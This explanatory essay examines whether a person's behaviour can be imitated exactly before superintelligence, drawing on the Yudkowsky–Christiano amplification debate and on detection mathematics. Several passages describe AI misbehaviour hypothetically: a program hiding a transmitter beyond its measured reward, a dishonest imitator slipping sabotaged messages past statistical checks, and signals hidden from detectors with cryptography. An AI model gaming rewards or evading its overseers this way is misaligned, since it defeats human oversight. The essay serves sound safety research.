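# Whether a specific person's behaviour can be copied perfectly before superintelligence exists

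## Where the question comes from

An exact imitation of a person is a system that learns from examples of that person's behaviour and whose outputs have the same probabilities as the person's in every situation it may encounter. The person being imitated is called the target. Learning from examples distinguishes the system from a computer simulation that engineers build from a scan of the person's brain. Nobody has built an exact imitation. Researchers in AI safety want to know whether anyone could, and whether they could do so before superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks.

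It matters whether a perfect imitation can come before superintelligence because developers could use the imitation to help make more powerful AI safe. If they had good reason to trust the person being copied, an exact imitation would be just as trustworthy. It could also run faster than a human thinks and in many copies at once, so it could do a large share of the safety work. But if only a superintelligence could produce the imitation, the plan would be circular, because the developers would already need a superintelligence they could trust to get the tool meant to help them build one.

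Imitation appeals to these researchers because reinforcement learning, the common alternative, has a known weakness. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it, but the reward covers only what somebody managed to measure. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A test can easily confirm that the program solves the cube in few moves. It is much harder to confirm that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory so that it gives off mobile phone signals. Exact imitation would avoid this problem because its outputs would have the same properties as the target's, so it would not hide a transmitter in the program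 if the target never would.

Paul Christiano, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, had made much the same point about a simple "copycat" AI, which predicts what its user would do and then does it. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano says its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not carry out an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

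Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, extend the argument from one trusted person to people in general. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of anybody and easy to distinguish from a real person. Most of the paper rebuts six arguments to the contrary, but its positive case depends on the premise that "an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well". This leaves open how well it would imitate them and how advanced it would first have to be.

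### How a system learns to imitate

Imitation learning works by repeated prediction. To imitate a target who answers a lot of email, developers collect the messages she received and the replies she wrote. The system gets a message and the beginning of her reply, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A program compares these probabilities with the word she actually wrote, then slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters) so that her word would have received a higher probability. After many rounds, the system can write its own replies by drawing one word at a time from its predicted probabilities.

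The comparison usually takes the form of a penalty equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the system gave to what the target really did. Suppose she signs off with "Cheers" 30% of the time and "Thanks" the other 70%, with nothing in the messages to indicate which. If the system gives "Cheers" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

−0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.1 this is about 0.76, and at *q* = 0.5 about 0.69. The minimum, about 0.61, is at *q* = 0.3. So the penalty pushes the system towards her actual frequencies rather than towards always choosing her favourite. An exact imitation would match those frequencies in every situation, including those that none of the examples cover.

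In *Against mimicry*, Christiano explains what it could mean for a person to be "in the AI's situation". The person operates the machine by remote control, so their outputs have the same format as the machine's. The person will see and know things that the machine doesn't, so the machine has to predict their outputs as best it can from its own inputs.

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argues that imitation is a dominant way of training AI, although people seldom describe it like that. Object recognition systems copy the humans who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. They copy how people in general do one narrow job, which is very different from copying how one person does everything.

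A language model learns to predict text. Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes the task as assigning as much probability as possible to the next word, for all the text on the internet. An enormous number of people wrote that text, so the model picks up many people's habits and has no particular reason to write like any one of them. Commercial chatbots then go through more training. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* mentions two of these later stages, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on people's judgements of its answers. These stages partly shape a chatbot's usual manner.

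Developers have two main ways to make a general language model behave like a particular person. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as the target's own messages. This changes the model's parameters and therefore its general tendencies, such as how long its replies are, which jokes it makes, and how it responds when the target would be annoyed. Retrieval doesn't change the parameters. Instead, a search program finds records relevant to a question, such as an old message about a cousin's wedding, and adds them to the model's input. The model can then answer with a fact it never learned in training. Developers can easily combine the two methods by giving retrieved records to a fine-tuned model.

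### What counts as a superintelligence

"Superintelligence" has more than one definition, and some are stricter than others. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades machine performance within a single field, from subhuman through "par-human" and weakly superhuman to strongly superhuman, which means better than all humans by a significant margin. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive field. Optimal performance is enough because in some games, such as noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat a competent human. A looser and very common definition, which the engineering association IEEE also reports, requires an AI to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all" fields of interest. Under either definition, a chess program that no human can beat is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

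*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, uses a more demanding definition of artificial superintelligence: a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. An AI could outdo every individual scientist, lawyer and engineer alive and still not qualify, if it couldn't match what ten thousand of them achieve together. If exact imitation takes a superintelligence in this sense, the imitator must surpass whole institutions, whereas the usual definition requires only that it be well beyond the best individuals. The claim is therefore much stronger on the DeepMind group's definition and needs a stronger argument.

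Current AI meets neither standard, although it is superhuman at a growing number of tasks. Genewein and colleagues give examples of what frontier systems can already do at high cost, including generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and finding nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, with draft patches for them. They still place superintelligence in the future, and say even human-level general intelligence may take anywhere from a few years to much longer.

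### The amplification proposal and the 2018 exchange

The question of exact imitation became prominent through Christiano's plan, usually called iterated amplification. A copy of a person can do no more than the person can, so the plan gets extra ability from teamwork. The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the ideal is the answer a person would give if they could put sub-questions to copies of themselves, who could put sub-questions to further copies, and so on. To approach that ideal, developers first train a model to imitate the person at some job. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising the plan, gives the example of a personal assistant who hands one copy of the model the scheduling of a client's meetings, another the lunch order and another the household budget, then combines the results into better decisions than they could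 reach unaided. The developers next train a new model to imitate the person and copies working as a team. Copies of the new model then assist the person in the next round, and the cycle repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) says that, if all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of "an exponentially large team of copies" of the person.

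Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five toy problems, one of which was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64. The system learned to solve them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a short hand-written program took the place of the person, so the experiments did not test how well a machine can imitate a human. The system needed tens of thousands of examples of how that program broke problems into parts. The researchers expected realistic tasks to require far more, and suggested that modelling a real person might take a high-quality language model.

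Yudkowsky's critique came out the same year, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. Much of it deals with other matters, chiefly whether a huge team of trustworthy members is itself trustworthy when no member understands what the whole team is doing. But Yudkowsky found exact imitation the most interesting idea in the plan, and he questioned its feasibility, arguing that any AI able to learn such an imitation would already be a superintelligence. Summing up all his objections, he wrote that the approach could not deliver a powerful and trustworthy AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence", meaning one whose aims agree with those of the people it serves.

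Christiano agreed that exact imitation would deal with hidden extras like the Rubik's Cube transmitter, but added, "I don't think that it's plausible". He hoped to deal with such extras by having a smarter AI oversee the one in training, with some view of its inner workings, and by using techniques to find the situations where a model is most likely to behave badly. With those in place, he thought, imperfect imitations might be good enough. *Against mimicry* also argues that most realistic systems will be unable to match a human exactly in any rich field of activity.

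Some of the confusion about what the plan required came from its supporters. The guest post assumes that the first model reaches "nearly human-level capabilities" by imitation, though it acknowledges that this would take much more powerful imitation learning than existed. A reader commented that the assumption was misleading and cited a discussion in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it.

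Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether amplification needed exact imitation, but hardly at all about whether exact imitation was achievable. Nobody in the exchange argued that it was. Yudkowsky presented his claim as close to obvious, and Christiano had no reason to contest it, since his plan did not depend on the answer.

Other plans do depend, or nearly depend, on copying a person's behaviour perfectly. Cole Wyeth's essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes a program that learns about one particular person, largely by observing them, until it acts as they would. Wyeth doubts that "human values" exist for an AI to adopt, and advocates aligning one AI to one person. Other researchers would rather copy the brain directly. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* explains that an upload of a human might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language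 model.

AI companies have begun to use AI for safety research without having it imitate a particular person. In one experiment, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose language model, propose and test alignment ideas and share their findings on a forum. This somewhat resembles Christiano's team of copies, but these copies are not modelled on a trusted individual, so there has to be some other reason to trust them.

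### Three separate questions

"Can a person be copied perfectly before superintelligence?" runs together several things that call for different evidence.

A person produces a limited amount of behaviour in a lifetime, and records capture only some of it. Those records might not be enough to determine what the person would do in new situations. If so, no learner, however intelligent, could be sure of copying the person perfectly.

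In 2018, Yudkowsky denied that anything less than a superintelligence could copy a specific person's behaviour perfectly. Whether he was right depends on how much ability the task requires, not on whether AI progress continues. Experiments on today's systems can provide evidence, for instance by showing whether skill at a task and skill at imitating a particular person at that task improve together.

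Even if a system well short of superintelligence were enough to copy a person's behaviour perfectly, superintelligence could arrive first because more people are working on it. Somebody would still have to choose a person to copy, collect the data, build the imitation and check it, and a company pursuing raw capability has no need to wait for them. The imitation must also be finished early enough for the copies to do safety research before the more powerful system is switched on.

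## What would count as a perfect copy

If a perfect copy had to give the same answers as the person, word for word, even the person could not meet the standard. Suppose she writes a twenty-word reply to an email, and each word had a one in four chance of coming next. The whole reply then had a probability of about one in a trillion. If she could answer the same email again with no memory of the first time, she would almost certainly write something different. Yudkowsky notes in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that the exact output of a human is always very improbable, even if the human can only send text messages.

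Survey participants often change their answers when researchers repeat a question two weeks later, even when they have only a few answers to choose from. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites the political scientists Zaller and Feldman's explanation that people answer by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. For example, someone who has just read about a shortage of nurses may view immigration more favourably than she did last week. A copy that gave the same answer every time would miss this variation in her behaviour.

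### Matching probabilities

The definition of exact imitation therefore uses probabilities. Let *h* be everything the copy has to go on, such as the conversation so far, its records of the past and the date. Let *r* be a possible response. The target gives response *r* with probability P(*r* | *h*) and the copy gives it with probability Q(*r* | *h*). The copy is exact if

Q(*r* | *h*) = P(*r* | *h*) for every response *r* and every situation *h*.

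The person being copied reacts to things the copy can't see, such as a headache. If she is curt on one morning in ten for reasons that never show up in her email, a perfect copy that sees only her email should also be curt on one morning in ten, though not necessarily the same ones.

A perfect copy has to match the person's probabilities within each situation, not just their overall habits. Two people might each agree to half of the favours they're asked for, with one helping friends and refusing strangers and the other doing the reverse. For this reason, Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues for making the measure of a copy's accuracy conditional on the situation, and calls this standard "climate fidelity". Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but they can say how often it rains in April. Similarly, no copy could follow the exact course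 of someone's life for long, but it could still have the right probabilities at each point. Brunet therefore considers it a mistake to compare a copy with what the original did six months later, since the original wouldn't have done the same thing twice either.

Researchers can't measure P(*r* | *h*) directly, because each situation in a person's life happens only once. They have to estimate the probabilities from a few near-repetitions and from assumptions about which situations are similar enough to pool. Any claim to have built an exact imitation would depend on those assumptions, and Brunet asks anyone who claims a copy is accurate to report them.

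Brunet also separates three properties that people often confuse when they call a copy convincing: behaving like a particular person, behaving like a human, and being an individual, meaning that the system visibly has a life of its own with things to lose. A chatbot playing a fictional character can seem thoroughly human without resembling anyone in particular, and a system can match someone's questionnaire answers without showing any sign of a continuing life. An exact imitation would have all three properties because the target has them, but an inexact imitation might have one without the others. A good result on an ordinary Turing test, where the judge only has to pick out the human, is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a specific person.

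### Why an accurate predictor can be a poor copy

Suppose the person being copied answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and "no" the other 20%, depending on her mood. Researchers ask her once and check whether a machine gives the same answer.

An exact copy says "yes" 80% of the time too. It agrees with her recorded answer when both say "yes" or both say "no", which happens with probability

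0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

A program that always says "yes" agrees with her 80% of the time. An exact copy agrees with her only 68% of the time, which is also how often she would agree with her own earlier answer. Anyone who chooses the system with the highest accuracy will therefore choose the program that always says "yes" over the exact copy.

The training penalty from the previous section, −ln *p*, doesn't have this flaw. The exact copy's average penalty is about 0.50. The program that always says "yes" gives "no" a probability of zero, so its penalty becomes infinite the first time she says "no".

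Language models behave somewhat like the crude program when they play survey respondents, matching the typical answer for a profile better than they match the individual. Suchecki and Florès gave two models profiles of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and had the models answer 15 questions about attitudes as each participant. The researchers then estimated the average answer that people with each profile would give. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated with that average at 0.59, and those from GPT-5-mini at 0.55. Real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44, because people with the same profile differ from one another. The models' answers correlated with those of the actual individuals at just 0.28 and 0.26. Rerunning a model on the same profile didn't recover these individual differences, since the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation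 that the profiles left unexplained. The experiment doesn't show how well a model would do with years of someone's messages instead of a profile.

Two other studies found the same lack of variety. The audit *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models each answer one survey item 20 times on behalf of each of 30 people. The standard deviation of the answers for any one person averaged 0.21 points. Someone who changed their answer by one point about once in every 22 times would show the same spread, and most people are less steady than that. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compared models with human shoppers, concludes that the models act more like predictors of a single answer for each condition than like systems that preserve the spread of human answers.

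Average error can also mislead. If most people score near the middle, a model can have a low average error by guessing near the middle for everybody, without having learned anything about anyone. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models did better on people with middling scores and often stayed near the middle for people with very high or very low ones. Having the posts didn't consistently help.

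### Distinguishing advantage

A better measure asks whether anybody could tell the copy from the target. A judge sees responses that come from the target or from the copy, with even odds, and guesses which. Brunet defines the judge's distinguishing advantage as

Adv = |2 × accuracy − 1|.

A judge who is right half the time has an advantage of 0, one who is right 75% of the time has 0.5, and one who is always right has 1. The vertical bars make the result positive, so a judge who is reliably wrong also counts as telling the two apart. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites a Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. Their accuracy was 27%, so their advantage was 0.46. The judges noticed some difference between the model and a person but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

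The judge's advantage against the program that always says "yes" grows with the number of questions. After one question, the judge's best strategy is to guess "copy" on a "yes" and "target" on a "no". This guess is always right when the program answers and right 20% of the time when the target does, for an accuracy of 60% and an advantage of 0.2. If the judge asks ten different questions, and the target has an independent 80% chance of answering "yes" to each, the target will say "yes" to all ten only about 11% of the time. The advantage rises to 0.89, and with twenty questions it is 0.99. The advantage against an exact copy stays at 0 however many questions the judge asks.

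The result also depends on who is judging. Brunet suggests reporting both the average across a group of judges and the result for the most successful one, and treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different kinds of judge. Under adversarial scrutiny, where the judge knows an imitation may be present and chooses questions to expose it, the best judge's result is what matters, because one good line of questioning is enough to expose the copy.

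Mathematicians can say exactly how well the best possible judge would do. That judge knows both sets of probabilities, works out how likely the responses would be from the target and from the copy, and picks whichever is higher. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply a classical result to this judge: the two error rates (calling the human a machine and calling the machine a human) add up to 1 − TV. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities, all counted as positive:

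TV = ½ Σ |P(*r*) − Q(*r*)|.

With even odds, the best judge's accuracy is then (1 + TV)/2, so the best possible advantage is TV. For the program that always says "yes", it is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, as above. No real judge knows the target's probabilities, so real judges do worse, often much worse. If a panel of friends can't tell the copy from the target, this shows that their own advantage is small, but TV might still be large.

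A judge with more access to a copy is better at telling it from the person. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a theoretical paper about forecasting programs, sets out four levels of access. At the third, the judge can look up the program's forecast for any case, and at the fourth, the judge also gets its code. The code for a copy of a person would let a judge search for the questions where the copy's probabilities are furthest from the person's before asking any of them.

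Whether a copy counts as perfect also depends on the channels through which it is judged. A judge who gets voice as well as text can always ignore the voice, so the best possible judge never does worse with an extra channel and usually does better. A copy might be exact in text but have no voice or hands. Even a text chat has a second channel, which is timing. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of their own group. It waited at least ten seconds before answering and then typed at 40 words per minute, so that its speed wouldn't reveal it as a machine. Matching the target's text might be enough for an AI that only does research in writing, but a robot would also need to match the target's movements.

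### How small differences add up

A copy can be so close to the target that nobody could identify it from one message, yet still be easy to identify from a few hundred. To see why, suppose the copy had a 3% chance of writing a particular message and the target had a 2% chance. Seeing that message multiplies the odds that the copy wrote it by 1.5. Statisticians usually take logarithms so that they can add the evidence from many messages instead of multiplying it. Here the evidence is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 nats, where a nat is the unit of evidence for natural logarithms.

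Other messages will point the other way, but when the copy is doing the writing, the average is never negative. That average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ Q(*r*) ln [Q(*r*) / P(*r*)].

The average evidence per message is zero only if the person and the copy have the same probabilities of sending each message. Suppose each message provides 0.01 nats on average. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so the judge needs about 4.6 / 0.01 = 460 messages. Because of chance, the odds after 460 messages would typically be somewhere between 5 to 1 and 2,000 to 1.

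In the previous section, the target signed off with "Cheers" 30% of the time and "Thanks" 70% of the time. A copy that matches her in every other way but writes "Cheers" 36.6% of the time produces 0.01 nats of evidence per message. No friend would notice the difference, but a program that counted sign-offs would detect the copy fairly soon. The author whom Wellyanto and colleagues imitated sent about 169,000 messages between 2013 and 2024, or roughly 40 a day. At that rate, 460 messages take less than two weeks. For the odds to stay below 2 to 1 over a year, each message could carry only about 0.00005 nats, and the copy would have to write "Cheers" between about 29.6% and 30.4% of the time.

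Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version. If the total variation distance for a single sample is δ, the number of independent samples that the best judge needs grows in proportion to 1/δ². Halving δ therefore means the judge needs four times as many messages to reach the same confidence. Given enough messages, a judge with unlimited ability can eventually detect any copy that isn't exact.

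An inexact copy can be enough if the judges have limited ability. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) consider judges that are programs of limited size and can look at only a limited stretch of text at once. They prove that if training a network of the right size to predict the next word fully succeeds, no such judge can tell the network's text from the original with more than a chosen advantage ε. The developers don't need to know what the judge will look for.

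This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a copy, because developers already train language models by next-word prediction. But the proof covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers now in use, and it assumes that training finds the best possible settings. The required size grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, so halving the advantage can take a network 16 times as large, and the bound on running time grows much faster still as the stretch of text gets longer. The guarantee is also an average over situations drawn from the same source as the original text. If the text is one person's email, the guarantee doesn't cover situations that never came up in her email, and an exact copy would have to match her in those too.

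### Copies that can be reset

Brunet conjectures that long tests will tend to expose copies that operators can save, duplicate and roll back. A person who breaks a promise can't undo the loss of a friend's trust, so she becomes careful about what she promises. If operators can restore a copy to yesterday's state, it has less to lose, and over months even a judge who had never met the target might notice that it acts as if nothing has lasting consequences.

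The conjecture depends on four conditions. The copy must have information about whether operators can reset it, and this must affect what it does. Events must have lasting effects on goals, resources or commitments that its behaviour depends on. Judges must interact with it over a long period and look for signs of caution, commitment and wear. Finally, there must be no easy, stable way to fake those signs. Brunet originally called this a theorem but withdrew the label, partly because a saved version that the copy knows nothing about can't change how it behaves. Brunet proposes testing the conjecture with an experiment that separately varies whether the copy believes operators can reset it and whether they actually do.

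The last condition is the most doubtful. Language models write convincingly about regret and caution without needing either, so the signs may be easy to fake. An exact imitation would, by definition, be as careful as the target, so the conjecture is about how hard such a copy is to build and doesn't rule one out. It is also unclear what the copy should match. A person who learned that somebody could restore her to yesterday's state might become careless too. If a copy knows it can be restored, an exact imitation must do what she would do on learning the same about herself, and no record of her life includes that situation. Brunet knows of no published study in which judges dealt with a copy for weeks or months, so the conjecture is untested for now.

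### How strict the test should be

People who discuss perfect copies have very different tests in mind. The easiest test to pass is fooling people who know the target. Wellyanto and colleagues propose a "Personal Imitation Game", in which a judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with the target and an impersonator, without knowing which is which. The impersonator can be a machine or one of the target's friends, so researchers can compare the two. Everyone discusses a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The judge can't ask "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", because one such question would expose the impersonator.

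This is a sensible design for comparing impersonators, but it would miss most flaws. When the researchers ran the game with human players only, the target wrote about 23 messages per round. If each message from a copy provided 0.01 nats of evidence that it was a copy, a round would provide 0.23 nats, which moves the odds from even to about 1.26 to 1. Even the best possible judge would do only slightly better than guessing. Within two weeks of ordinary messaging, the odds against the same copy would reach 100 to 1.

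Roko, a writer on the forum LessWrong, proposes a far harder test and argues from it that safe AI is possible. In the "strong form" of the Turing test in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, a detector compares many copies of the person with an equally varied set of copies of the machine over about a year of life. The copies start out in different states, such as sleepy, tipsy, surprised or distracted, and the detector sees only the information they put out. It can be made of any humans and machines, provided that its total computation is at most 10³⁰ operations, which would take a computer doing a billion billion operations per second about 30,000 years. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum allows 10³⁵. The machine passes if no such detector can find a statistical difference.

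This is the distributional definition with a limit on the judge, and it is much closer to exact imitation than a ten-minute chat. It can't be carried out, because nobody can make many copies of a person and have them live through the same year. Commenters objected to calling it a test. One compared it to a trustworthiness test for bank tellers. If a teller passes and then robs the bank, it makes no sense to say the teller failed the test, because the purpose of a test is to find out beforehand. Roko answered that it is a purely mathematical criterion, like a building's centre of mass, which a machine either satisfies or doesn't. Both are partly right. A machine that behaves like the target only while people are watching isn't an exact imitation, since the definition covers every situation. But developers can't use the criterion to get the evidence they need before deciding whether to switch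 the machine on.

Yudkowsky's standard is the strictest. He wants an imitation exact enough to rule out every harmful property the target doesn't have, including those no human could detect. A Turing test can't establish this, because an imitation could pass while having harmful properties the judge can't see. Even Roko's detector could miss a signal hidden with good enough cryptography.

Yudkowsky also explains why checking the copy's probabilities against a real person would be slow. Suppose a dishonest imitator moves one millionth of the probability from messages the target might really send to sabotaged ones. For any single message, the best judge's advantage in telling the imitator from the target is about 0.000001. Each comparison with something the real person wrote provides about a millionth of a nat of evidence against the imitator, so reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven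 million comparisons. In his version, each comparison takes a day of someone's work. A large team of copies that exchanged a quadrillion messages would send about a billion sabotaged ones. Christiano replied that a cleverer method could probably catch each bad imitator with a small, fixed number of samples, though he called this a best guess and did not give the method.

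## The argument that exact imitation needs a superintelligence

Yudkowsky never laid out his 2018 argument step by step. Put in order, the relevant passages of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* contain four premises:

1. Imitating someone exactly is a narrower target than equalling or surpassing their skill.
2. An imitator needs all of the target's abilities in addition to its own.
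3. To learn an exact imitation, a system must be able to learn rules of behaviour as complex as a whole human brain.
4. Any system that can learn such rules is a superintelligence.

If this argument is right, anyone who wants the copy must first get an untrusted superintelligence to imitate faithfully. Yudkowsky thinks the lack of trust would make this even harder, because developers couldn't safely let the system choose its own questions to ask the target. It would have to learn from a fixed set of examples instead.

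### A narrower target than skill

Yudkowsky's example is Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master of the board game Go. He thinks it would be harder to build a program that imitates Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar than one that beats him. Imitating Shusaku means playing in one particular way out of the many that would be equally strong.

Suppose that in each of twenty positions there were two equally good moves, and Shusaku chose a particular one of them 90% of the time. A program that tossed a coin each time would be as strong as he was. But a scholar who knew his preferences would get about 0.51 nats of evidence per move on average, or about 10 nats over all twenty. That corresponds to odds of more than 20,000 to 1 that Shusaku wasn't playing.

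An exact copy of Shusaku would have to play as well as he did, so copying him is a narrower target than equalling his strength. But the copy would not be stronger than him, because it would win only about half its games against him. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on the claim that matching all of someone's preferences is harder than exceeding their strength. Chess fits this claim, since programs could beat every human long before researchers trained any to play like a particular person.

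Hitting a narrow target doesn't always take intelligence, though. A ten-digit phone number is one possibility in ten billion, but anyone who has it written down can dial it. Copying a person takes a great deal of information about them, and takes intelligence only to work out what the records leave out. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the 2018 exchange in a newsletter, took Yudkowsky to be claiming that exact imitation is harder to create than superintelligence. The narrowness of the target is a good reason to believe that, but a much weaker reason to believe that the imitator must itself be a superintelligence, since something can be hard to build without being very intelligent.

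### The target's abilities on top of the imitator's own

Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to pass a strict Turing test would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth. He points out that a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that would take the calculator's arithmetic as well as all the usual human abilities. Christiano replied, "Totally agree." He was relying on other safeguards, and said he would largely accept that he was doomed if someone convinced him that either of the two main ones was impossible.

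The example works because a human and a calculator are so different. A second calculator of the same model imitates the first perfectly without any extra abilities. Similarly, a finished copy of a person needs only that person's abilities, and it would no longer be exact if it ever displayed another. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for an imitator that has other abilities and plays the person as a role. Today's language models work this way, since they know far more than any one person does, but a copy doesn't have to.

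The target's existence proves that a human brain is enough to behave exactly as she does, but not that anyone could learn to do it from outside. Her genes and upbringing produced her without having to match any record of her behaviour. A learner has to infer what made her write as she did from what she wrote, and that may take far more ability than she has. So even if a copy is no cleverer than she is, finding it might require a much cleverer system.

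Yudkowsky accepts that the copy needs only the abilities a person can show before the test ends. In the version of Christiano's plan that he was criticising, each copy would work for a day. This limit still leaves a lot to copy, because a person can learn new things within a day. Elsewhere in the critique, he imagines an assistant who starts the day knowing only arithmetic and understands algebra by the end of it. An exact copy of her would have to learn algebra at the same speed and get stuck in the same places.

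### Only the situations that occur

An exact imitation must match the person in every situation the copy may encounter, so developers can make exact imitation easier by keeping the copy out of most situations. For example, a copy that only does research by text message doesn't need to match how the person would react to a kitchen fire.

In a forum discussion of imitation as a route to safe AI, one participant argued that imitating a few people should be about as hard as building an AI that pursues goals, because an AI with goals has to model the world, including the people in it. Such an AI also has to work out how people would respond to plans it ends up rejecting, whereas an imitator only has to deal with situations that actually come up.

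Another participant answered that the imitator has to model people in much more detail than an AI with a goal, which can model them as roughly as its goal allows. A chess program can ignore them altogether. The imitator has to match everything the target does. If a photograph reminds the target of a childhood holiday and makes her next message a little warmer, the copy's next message has to be warmer too, even though this has nothing to do with the research. This answer seems right for exact imitation. It means that an AI could become dangerous while still having only a crude idea of what any individual would do.

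Limiting the situations also helps least with the work that safety researchers have in mind. Yudkowsky wants an imitation that stays a good person under "odd strains", such as belonging to the enormous team of copies in Christiano's plan. Nobody has been in that position, so no record shows what the person being copied would do.

### Whether predicting someone is harder than being them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky makes the more general argument that a language model may need more intelligence to predict a text than its author needed to write it.

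One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The page's writer started with the texts and computed the hashes. A model that predicts the page from left to right gets each hash before its text, so it can only predict the text by reversing the function. The same model could easily write a convincing page of its own by starting with the texts, as the writer did.

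Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples of text that is harder to predict than to produce. Scientists learn their results by running experiments, while the model has to predict the results section without running them. Someone may spend an hour writing a rap battle that the model must predict with no time to prepare. People who make up nonsense words can choose any they like, but the model has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that reads a person's whole social media history, hears three of their made-up words, and assigns a 20% probability to the fourth being "mongo". Such a mind could imitate the person's mistakes, as an actress would, without being as prone to mistakes itself.

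Eliezer Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task language models are trained on is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that the comparison makes no sense as it stands. Part of what human brains do is predict their own sensory input, such as the activity of light-sensitive cells in the retina. Doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, because either would require understanding nearly everything, but humans do it only well enough to get by. Kulveit thought a fair comparison must state how well each task has to be done. On realistic standards, he thought neither was clearly harder, since GPT-4 would fail at living a human life and humans would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does.

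Yudkowsky agreed that the general claim Kulveit attacked is false, and said he hadn't meant to make it. He was answering people who believe that a system trained on human text can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it. He is right on that narrower point, because better predictions keep lowering the training penalty well past the human level.

Kulveit's objection has less force for exact imitation, which does specify how well the task has to be done. But the examples carry over only in part. Suppose the target publishes the hash of a secret forecast, as people sometimes do to prove later what they predicted, and plans to reveal the forecast next week. If developers switch the copy on before then, without access to her notes, it can only do what she would do by reversing the hash, which even a superintelligence probably couldn't do. So on the strictest reading of the definition, some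 exact imitations are impossible for any system. If the copy had published the hash itself, it would know the forecast and could reveal it.

Moods raise the same problem in a milder form. Say the target is tired on one morning in ten, and that she sends curt replies 90% of the time when she is tired and 10% of the time otherwise. Before she has written anything, the chance that her next reply will be curt is

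0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Suppose one curt reply from a person raises the probability that she is tired from 10% to 50%, and the chance that her next reply is curt also rises to 50%. She doesn't calculate these probabilities, because she is either tired or not. A system that predicts her has to keep track of every state she might be in, which is more work than being in one of them.

A predictor with better information has less extra work to do. One forum comment compared the predictor to someone doing a job blindfolded, who lacks information rather than intelligence. A copy that starts work at the beginning of the morning can avoid the calculation. It can pick a mood at random, tired one time in ten, and keep it until lunch, and its replies will have exactly the right probabilities. An ordinary language model would need somewhere private to write the mood down, because it works out each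 word from the text so far. The learner can't avoid the calculation, because the records it learns from don't include the target's mood. The 2023 argument is therefore better evidence about the ability needed to find a copy than about the ability the copy itself needs.

### Whether a learner can represent a brain

According to the 2018 critique, the imitator's "learnable hypothesis space" must include systems equivalent to entire human brains. A hypothesis space is the set of rules a learner could end up following. In a neural network, each possible setting of the parameters gives one rule. Researchers call a learning problem realizable if the set contains the true rule.

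If the learner can't represent a pattern in the target's behaviour, more data eventually stops helping. Suppose the target signs off with "Cheers" in 80% of her emails on Fridays and 17.5% on the other four working days, or 30% overall. A learner that can't represent the day of the week will settle on 30% for every day. Its average log loss will be about 0.61, compared with a best possible of about 0.47, and more emails won't close that gap of 0.14.

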